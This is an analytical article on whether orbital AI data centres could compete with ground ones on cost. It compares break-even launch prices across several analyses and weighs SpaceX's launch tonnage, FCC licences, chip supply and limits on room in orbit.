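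A commenter on Forethought's study suggested using robots to service satellites in orbit. Radiators and other parts that barely wear out could stay in space while the robots swapped the chips, so the operator would not have to burn up a good satellite every five years. Turyshev's most recent paper estimates the savings, according to Tomaswick (2026) in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* Replacing only the computers every four years would cut the cargo by 43% compared with replacing the entire spacecraft. But the cost of each completed calculation would fall by only 10%, because most of the money goes to new processors and memory. Replacing only the processors and keeping the old memory and network would be worse. Data could not reach the new chips fast enough, so output would be 17% lower, and the system would cost 15% more than one with a full set of new computers.

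Turyshev's overall result is less favourable to orbit than Forethought's at the same launch price. With launch at $100 per kilogram, orbital data centres would cost 19% to 29% more than those on Earth at current electricity prices. They would break even if electricity on Earth cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial users pay in Texas. Even in California, where electricity costs about 21 cents, a data centre would be cheaper than one in orbit.

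Cheaper rockets alone would probably not close this gap. Tomaswick puts the replacement cargo for one gigawatt at 12,000 tonnes a year, which costs $1,200 per kilowatt per year to launch at $100 per kilogram. Raising the price of electricity from 8 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1,500 per kilowatt per year to a power bill on Earth. Launching the replacement computers for free would therefore still leave orbit more expensive than a site on Earth with cheap power.

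### Deutsche Bank's forecast

Deutsche Bank's analysts are much more optimistic. In *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！*, Long Yue (2026) describes their model of 14 July 2026 for Chinese investors. The model compares the cost of one gigawatt, excluding computing hardware, and follows three generations of SpaceX's planned computing satellites, AI1, AI2 and AI3.

| Stage | Launch price per kilogram | Power per tonne of satellite | Cost in orbit | Cost on Earth |
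|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, general-purpose satellites | $1,429 | – | $115 billion | $20 billion |
| 2029, AI1 | $398 | 70 kW | $27 billion | $23 billion |
| 2032, AI2 | $170 | 85–90 kW | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Later, AI3 | $43 | 100 kW | $9 billion | More than $27 billion |

The analysts thus expect orbital data centres to become cheaper than those on Earth by 2032, at a launch price of $170 per kilogram. But that result depends little on the launch price. At 87.5 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of AI2 satellites weighs about 11,400 tonnes and costs about $1.9 billion to launch, an eighth of the $15 billion total. If the launch price stayed at $398 per kilogram, the total would be under $18 billion, still well below the $25 billion on Earth. Launch would have to cost about $1,000 per kilogram before orbit stopped being cheaper.

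A gigawatt of AI1 satellites weighs about 14,300 tonnes, and launch accounts for some $5.7 billion of the $27 billion cost. To match the ground cost of $23 billion, the launch price would have to fall to about $120 per kilogram. The break-even price then rises to $1,000 within three years, almost entirely because the analysts expect SpaceX to build satellites much more cheaply. They assume, for instance, that the cost of radiators will fall from $8,000 per square metre in 2027 to $1,000 by AI3. These radiators pump liquid through panels, a design so far used only on space stations and crewed spacecraft.

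The assumptions about ground costs also favour orbit. The analysts start from a facility that costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and spread the whole cost over five years. If the buildings last 20 years, as Forethought assumes, the ground cost without computing hardware comes to between $11.2 billion and $16.9 billion, and $15 billion in orbit would fall within that range.

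Deutsche Bank's assumptions are worth checking because investment banks earn fees when companies in a growing industry raise money, but this does not make its conclusion wrong. According to a headline carried with Long's article, Barclays estimated in June that space data centres cost three times as much as those on Earth and would struggle to compete with them within ten years.

### Estimates from consultants, analysts and an academic

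The consultancy BCG is closer to Barclays. It puts the cost in orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on Earth today and about 1.5 times in a decade. It still expects satellites to win 10% to 15% of the market for AI data centres by 2040, from customers with special needs, such as governments with data that must never cross a border. Its rival Bain expects the launch cost of each unit of computing to fall by as much as 80% by 2035 and thinks orbit could approach parity if satellites also become cheaper and more powerful for their weight. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana, Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, 2026) places parity in the late 2030s.

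At the optimistic end, the news site ForkLog reports a model in which Starlink-class satellites in a high orbit match a ground cost of $12 per watt when launch costs about $500 per kilogram, and satellites designed for computing match it at $1,000. Below about $100 per kilogram, further cuts in the launch price hardly matter in the model because equipment makes up most of the cost.

van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, calculates that launching a gigawatt of satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, a small sum beside the $35 billion to $60 billion for a data centre on Earth. But the calculation takes its 10 tonnes per megawatt from Musk's own target and leaves out the price of the satellites. Van Berkel thinks communication between satellites is the bigger obstacle, at least for training large AI models, since thousands of chips must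 exchange data constantly and laser links carry much less than the cables in a building. Answering users' requests needs less of this traffic, so it may be feasible in orbit. An operator who can sell only that kind of work may also earn less from each satellite, which none of the break-even prices takes into account.

### Changing the mass alone

Mass estimates range from van Berkel's 10 tonnes per megawatt to 77.6 tonnes per megawatt for the heaviest design in *The $200/kg Threshold*. The lightest design in that paper weighs 21.3 tonnes per megawatt. Cooling accounts for much of the difference between the two designs. The light one has 4 tonnes of radiators per megawatt, running at 127°C, while the heavy one has 15 tonnes, running at 47°C. Hotter radiators shed more heat from the same area, but the chips limit how hot the radiators can be.

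To see what mass does by itself, suppose that a data centre costs $12 million per megawatt to build on Earth, the middle of the analysis's range of $10 million to $14 million. Suppose also that the satellites cost $8 million per megawatt to build whatever they weigh. That leaves $4 million per megawatt for launch:

break-even launch price = $4,000,000 / mass per megawatt in kilograms

The last column gives the cumulative mass at which Google's learning curve reaches each price.

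| Satellite mass | Break-even launch price | Threshold mass on Google's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes per megawatt | $400 per kilogram | 43,000 tonnes |
| 21.3 tonnes | $188 | 450,000 tonnes |
| 41.4 tonnes | $97 | 3.5 million tonnes |
| 77.6 tonnes | $52 | 25 million tonnes |

Doubling the mass of the satellites halves the launch price per kilogram an operator can afford, which multiplies the required tonnage by 8.6 at a 20% learning rate. Cutting the mass by 10% reduces the required tonnage by more than a quarter. In the short run, this would bring break-even closer than any plausible change in launch traffic would.

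The example understates the cost of heavy satellites, which are usually more expensive to build. If satellites cost $193 per kilogram to build, the heaviest design would cost $15 million per megawatt before launch, and no launch price could make it competitive.

### Satellite life and the price of power

That example also leaves out electricity, which favours orbit, and the short life of satellites, which counts against it. The next table includes both for the 41.4-tonne design. It keeps the same building costs, spreads the cost of the ground buildings over 20 years, adds 20% to the power bill for cooling and other overheads, and assumes a required return of 10% for both orbit and ground.

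| Electricity price on Earth | Break-even launch price, satellites last 5 years | Break-even launch price, satellites last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $13 per kilogram | $140 per kilogram |
| 16 cents | $90 | $265 |
| 25 cents | $175 | $405 |

With five-year satellites and cheap power, an orbital data centre would break even at a launch price of only $13 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that this is the least SpaceX could spend per kilogram on propellant and ground operations for a Starship flight carrying 150 tonnes. Doubling the electricity price raises the break-even launch price by $77 per kilogram, and doubling the satellites' life instead raises it by $127. By comparison, Google's break-even price of $200 and Forethought's of $100 differ by $100.

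A ten-year life is hard to achieve for a computer. If the chips are obsolete after four or five years, the satellites need either robotic servicing or customers who will pay for old chips. Power prices also differ between operators on Earth. An operator who would otherwise wait years for a grid connection might pay 16 or 25 cents to get power sooner, so the first customers for orbital computing could break even at several times the launch price that the industry as a whole would need.

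The cost of building satellites has just as strong an effect. If satellites cost $6 million per megawatt instead of $8 million, every price in the table would rise by about $48 per kilogram. At $10 million, the price for five-year satellites and 8-cent power would be negative.

### From break-even prices to tonnes

The table uses Google's learning curve to convert each of these prices into the tonnage needed to reach it. It starts from Google's $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes and keeps the learning rate at 20%.

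| Launch price per kilogram | Estimate that points to it | Threshold mass |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | ForkLog: Starlink-class satellites in high orbit | 21,000 tonnes |
| $250 | Forethought: solar power alone, against solar and gas on Earth | 184,000 tonnes |
| $200 | Google: launch alone, against electricity | 370,000 tonnes |
| $170 | Deutsche Bank: satellites of 2032 | 610,000 tonnes |
| $100 | Forethought: the whole data centre | 3.2 million tonnes |
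| $50 | Forethought: power cheaper than any source on Earth | 27 million tonnes |

The best-known threshold, 370,000 tonnes, comes from one of the least complete comparisons, because it sets only the cost of launch against the electricity bill. The threshold rises to 3.2 million tonnes if the cost of Forethought's whole data centre has to match that of one on Earth. If SpaceX launched only 370,000 tonnes and the price followed the curve exactly, an operator with Forethought's costs would still be paying twice the break-even launch price.

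These tonnages are imprecise. At $100 per kilogram, the threshold is about 590,000 tonnes with a 24% learning rate and 9.7 million with an 18% rate, the two ends of Google's range. Starting the curve from Falcon Heavy's 2026 price and SpaceX's total to date would raise every figure in the table about twelvefold. Setting the break-even price 20% too low would also double the threshold.

In the reuse models, SpaceX's cost falls to $50 per kilogram once each vehicle has flown 36 times with 150 tonnes on board, long before 27 million tonnes have been launched. If the models are right, an operator's main concerns will be SpaceX's margin and the price of the satellites.

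## Where the required tonnage would come from

On Google's curve, the launch price reaches $200 per kilogram once SpaceX has launched about 368,000 tonnes. SpaceX had launched about 6,850 tonnes by the end of 2025. To reach the total by the end of 2035, it would have to launch about 361,000 more, or about 36,000 a year. That is 16 times what SpaceX launched in 2025 and 11 times what the world launched that year.

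SpaceX could start lower and build up. Its annual tonnage would need to grow 49% a year from the 2025 level to reach about 120,000 tonnes in 2035. Tonnage grew 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, then slipped in the first half of 2026. If 2026 ends level with 2025, the required rate for the remaining nine years rises to 58%. SpaceX has come close to the 49% rate over a shorter period, raising its Falcon launches 46% a year from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, but it had Starlink satellites to fill those flights.

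### What the trend would supply

Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario has launch capacity growing 13.3% a year. It covers every launch company and counts what the rockets could lift, not what they carried. SpaceX's actual payload in 2025 was about 45% of the world's 4,900 tonnes of capacity. The table shows the tonnage this trend would add from 2026 onwards if SpaceX's payload stayed at 45% of world capacity.

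| | Added by 2035 | Added by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity, central scenario (13.3% a year) | 104,000 tonnes | 230,000 tonnes |
| World capacity, bullish scenario (21% a year) | 162,000 tonnes | 464,000 tonnes |
| SpaceX's payload, central scenario | 47,000 tonnes | 104,000 tonnes |
| SpaceX's payload, bullish scenario | 73,000 tonnes | 210,000 tonnes |
| Needed for $300 per kilogram on Google's curve | 98,000 tonnes | – |
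| Needed for $200 per kilogram on Google's curve | 361,000 tonnes | – |

The central scenario matches Google's smaller case, in which the price falls to about $300 by the mid-2030s, only if SpaceX is credited with the capacity of every rocket in the world. Counting only its own payload, SpaceX would reach the $300 tonnage in 2040, about five years late. Even the bullish scenario for the whole world supplies less than half the tonnage that Google's $200 case needs by 2035.

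Terzi and Nicoli extrapolated from past traffic, so their scenarios would be too low if a large new kind of customer appeared. Google's $200 case requires such a customer.

### Traffic that would fly anyway

Starlink is the only large source of tonnage today. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite networks, has authorised 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. SpaceX must launch half of them by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. Building the whole fleet from V3 satellites would take 250 Starship flights carrying 60 each, for a total of about 25,000 tonnes. Replacing the fleet every five years would mean launching about 5,000 tonnes a year.

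SpaceX eventually wants about 42,000 Starlink satellites. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) calculates that maintaining that fleet would take about 140 Starship launches a year, or 14,000 tonnes at 100 tonnes each. Ten years at that rate would exceed what Google's $300 case requires but fall well short of its $200 case. This tonnage is an upper limit, because the FCC (2026) put off its decision on satellites beyond the first 15,000, and the full fleet would also need enough subscribers to pay for it.

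At the rate of early 2026, SpaceX's flights for other customers would supply less than 1% of the 36,000 tonnes a year on Google's path. Military orders may raise that share. The U.S. Space Force has given SpaceX a $2.29 billion order for a communications network in orbit, and the research firm Sacra describes another Pentagon contract, worth $2 billion, that could lead to as many as 600 satellites for tracking aircraft and missiles. If each were as heavy as a Starlink V3, 600 satellites would weigh about 1,000 tonnes.

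Starlink at its full planned size and all other operators might together supply 15,000 tonnes a year. The other 21,000 tonnes would have to come from a business that barely exists, most obviously orbital computing.

### Orbital computing as its own customer

If all 370,000 tonnes were computing satellites, they would provide between about 5 and 37 gigawatts of computing, depending on how much the satellites weigh per kilowatt.

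| Satellite mass per gigawatt | Whose figure | Computing from 370,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tonnes | Musk's target, used by van Berkel | 37 GW |
| 15,000 tonnes | The startup Starcloud's planned satellite | 25 GW |
| 21,300 tonnes | *The $200/kg Threshold*, lightest design | 17 GW |
| 41,400 tonnes | The same analysis, reference design | 9 GW |
| 77,600 tonnes | The same analysis, heaviest design | 5 GW |

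Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2030, so the world could plausibly use this much computing. The capacity in service in 2035 would be lower than in the table, because satellites launched before 2031 would have reached the end of their five-year lives.

Operators will buy launches in bulk once the price is low enough, but on a learning curve the price falls only after somebody has launched the tonnage. Early launches are priced above what they are worth to customers, and somebody has to pay the difference.

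Wright's law also gives the size of that difference. As cumulative mass grows from M₁ to M₂ and the price falls from P₁ to P₂, the total that customers pay is the area under the curve:

total paid = (P₂ × M₂ − P₁ × M₁) / (1 − b)

With 7,900 tonnes launched by mid-2026, Google's curve gives a price of about $690 per kilogram. The price would fall to $200 at a cumulative 368,000 tonnes, and customers would pay about $100 billion for the launches until then, an average of $280 per kilogram. The same tonnage at $200 per kilogram would cost $72 billion, so operators who break even at that price would together lose about $28 billion. Operators with Forethought's break-even price of $100 would lose about $143 billion, because the price doesn't reach $100 until 3.2 million tonnes have been launched.

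These calculations use an optimistic starting price, since SpaceX's posted prices are far above the curve. If the price instead starts at the $900 per kilogram implied by Voyager's Starship contract, the loss on the way to $200 is about $71 billion. But Starlink and military customers can afford more than $200, and any tonnage they supply reduces the loss.

### Who would fly at a loss

SpaceX is the most likely to accept the losses. It owns the AI company xAI, so it would be both the launch company and the customer. It would launch its own satellites at cost, about a quarter of what a rival would pay if SpaceX charged a margin as large as Falcon's, so it could break even on satellites that would lose money for anyone else.

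Forethought argues that SpaceX has a strategic reason to invest before orbital computing pays. Once both stages of Starship are reusable, the company will probably be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years. It could use that time to prove its designs, build up suppliers and secure orbital slots, which would protect it after competitors caught up. This is a sensible explanation of why SpaceX might want to invest, but it gives little indication of how long the company could fund the losses. Covering a $28 billion loss would take more than six years of Starlink's 2025 operating profit.

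The rockets would also cost less than the computing hardware. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, hardware for the nine gigawatts in the reference design's row would cost $230 billion. An owner prepared to spend that much could probably afford an extra $28 billion on launches, but it is less clear whether it would put the chips where no technician can reach them.

If launch costs fall because rockets are reused, rather than because total tonnage grows, lowering them depends much less on demand from space-based computing. Five Starships flying 25 times each would make 125 flights, and the authorised Starlink satellites alone would fill 250. SpaceX could therefore find out whether Starship is cheap to refly without launching any data centres.

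### What companies have filed

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's application for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million computing satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040.

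According to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026), SpaceX expects a Starship to carry 30 to 50 of these satellites. If a flight carries 100 tonnes, each satellite would weigh 2 to 3.3 tonnes. The 100,000 satellites due by 2035 would weigh 200,000 to 330,000 tonnes, so launching them on time would take SpaceX most of the way to Google's tonnage. The full million would weigh 2 to 3.3 million tonnes.

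The licence is weak evidence that any of this will fly. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, notes that the FCC required no bond, so SpaceX has no deposit to lose if it misses a deadline. Canales thinks the record supports a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. Canales used to work for Viasat, which had petitioned against the licence, but anyone can check the terms in the FCC's order. SpaceX had asked the agency to waive its usual deadlines, arguing that the schedule depended on Starship becoming fully and rapidly reusable.

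Starcloud, founded in 2024, has applied for 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts. According to Rising, each would weigh three tonnes and supply 200 kilowatts, so the constellation would weigh 264,000 tonnes. Replacing it every five years would take about 517 Starship launches a year. At $200 per kilogram, launching the whole constellation once would cost about $53 billion. Starcloud's latest funding round, announced in August, was $250 million.

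Starcloud may also struggle to buy flights at any price. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in August that being unable to book SpaceX launches in 2029 would be "challenging". Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* quotes SpaceX's warning in its prospectus that it may put its own payloads ahead of those of governments and other customers. There are few alternatives. In May 2026 a ground test destroyed Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket and its launch pad, and when the company flies again it will have its own 5,400-satellite network to launch. If SpaceX serves itself first while launches are scarce, outside demand won't add much to its tonnage in the years when progress down the learning curve most depends on it.

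Google's plans so far involve much less mass. If each of the 81 satellites in its example cluster weighed as much as a Starlink V2 mini, the cluster would weigh about 47 tonnes, half a Starship load.

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model, according to Forethought. Chinese operators would probably use Chinese rockets, so their tonnage would not count toward a learning curve fitted to SpaceX. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. Five are American, and the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application.

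### Forethought's two scenarios

Forethought approached the question from the supply side, estimating how many Starships SpaceX could build and how often each could fly.

In the slow scenario, SpaceX suffers many setbacks and does not achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030. By 2031 three factories have built 18 Starships, and each ship flies every six days. The 1,095 launches that year put about 4 gigawatts of computing in orbit.

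In the fast scenario, SpaceX reaches rapid reuse by 2027 and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. Each can fly again within a day, and the growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches that year. Up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030.

The "slow" scenario is faster than Google's forecast. At Forethought's 150 tonnes per flight, 1,095 launches would lift about 164,000 tonnes in a single year. If SpaceX kept up that pace, it would pass Google's 368,000 tonnes in early 2033, more than two years ahead of schedule. The two estimates are consistent on mass, since 164,000 tonnes for 4 gigawatts is almost exactly the 41 tonnes per megawatt of the reference design. At the same mass per megawatt, the fast scenario's 100 gigawatts would weigh about 4.1 million tonnes.

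The turnaround time is the weakest assumption. SpaceX's record for preparing a Falcon booster to fly again is nine days, so even the slow scenario assumes that whole Starships, including their heat shields, can be ready to fly again sooner than any booster has been. If each Starship needed 54 days, as the Shuttle did at its fastest, 18 of them would make about 120 flights a year.

Neither scenario includes a source of funding. Forethought's own cost model puts the slow scenario's 4 gigawatts at about $140 billion to build and run for five years, with launch at $100 per kilogram. The fast scenario's first condition was met when Starship began delivering Starlink V3 satellites in 2026. Its second condition looks unlikely to be met, because SpaceX has yet to refly an upper stage. Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but finds it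 credible that much of the new capacity built during the 2030s could go to orbit.

### Launch licences, pads and factories

American regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites, by Canales's count. The table compares that limit with the launch rates in the plans.

| Launches per year | Where the figure comes from | At 100 tonnes each | At 200 tonnes each |
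|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | Current approvals | 14,500 tonnes | 29,000 tonnes |
| 180 | Google's $200 case | 18,000 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes |
| 1,095 | Forethought's slow scenario | 110,000 tonnes | 219,000 tonnes |
| 8,760 | Musk's goal of one an hour | 876,000 tonnes | 1.75 million tonnes |

Google's path would require about two and a half times as many launches as are now approved if each flight carried V3's 100 tonnes, and somewhat more than are approved even at 200 tonnes. Starlink alone could use most of the approved launches, because a fleet of 42,000 satellites would need 140 a year. Kennedy reports that Musk aims to launch hourly in four or five years. At 100 tonnes per flight, that would still fall short of the million tonnes a year in SpaceX's prospectus.

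The limit on launches is probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. The aviation regulator has already raised the cap at SpaceX's Texas site from 5 launches a year to 25, and Sacra reports that SpaceX is looking for more sites in the United States and abroad. Forethought estimates that the 145 approved launches would put only about half a gigawatt in orbit each year, and that the total would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital computing to matter. It considers that increase plausible because two executive orders from 2025 direct agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. It also warns that launches on that scale could provoke new opposition and that a later administration might be less supportive.

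Google's path would require few new Starships if reuse works. At 25 flights per vehicle, 360 launches a year would wear out about 15 Starships. Launching a million tonnes a year would wear out 400 a year, more than the 365 that SpaceX has discussed as an eventual annual production goal. If each upper stage flew only once, Google's path would use about one a day at V3's payload.

### Chips and room in orbit

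Forethought expects chip production to hold back orbital computing more than launches will. SpaceX's target is 100 gigawatts a year. Van Berkel finds that projected investment in data centres in 2030 is well below that figure both for AI training and for answering users' requests, so SpaceX would have to obtain more AI chips than the projections allow for either use worldwide. According to an article in SpaceWar, optimists about SpaceX's shares are also counting on a chip from the Terafab project to catch up five or six generations of manufacturing technology.

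Google's path needs far fewer chips. Even with satellites as light as Musk's target, it averages under 4 gigawatts a year.

Space in low orbit is a firmer limit on the largest plans. Kennedy reports an estimate that LEO can safely hold about 100,000 active satellites. At three tonnes each, they would weigh 300,000 tonnes, and replacing them every five years would take 60,000 tonnes a year. Google's path fits within that limit. The estimate is rough, and heavier satellites would allow more tonnage, but SpaceX's million tonnes a year would keep roughly 1.7 million three-tonne satellites in orbit, about 17 times the estimate.

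The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for altitudes below 600 km, and Canales notes that nearly all the planned satellites would fly higher. SpaceX will presumably need further approval before it launches most of them.

Satellites launched on a five-year cycle also have to come down. Van Berkel cites a simulation by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up in the atmosphere each year and the aluminium oxide they leave changes temperatures in the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere, by about 1.5°C. Satellites would eventually re-enter at more than three times that rate on Google's path and a hundred times that rate on SpaceX's. The FCC ruled that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction. It also deferred a decision on SpaceX's request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the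 Sun. Either option would keep them out of the atmosphere but require more propellant.
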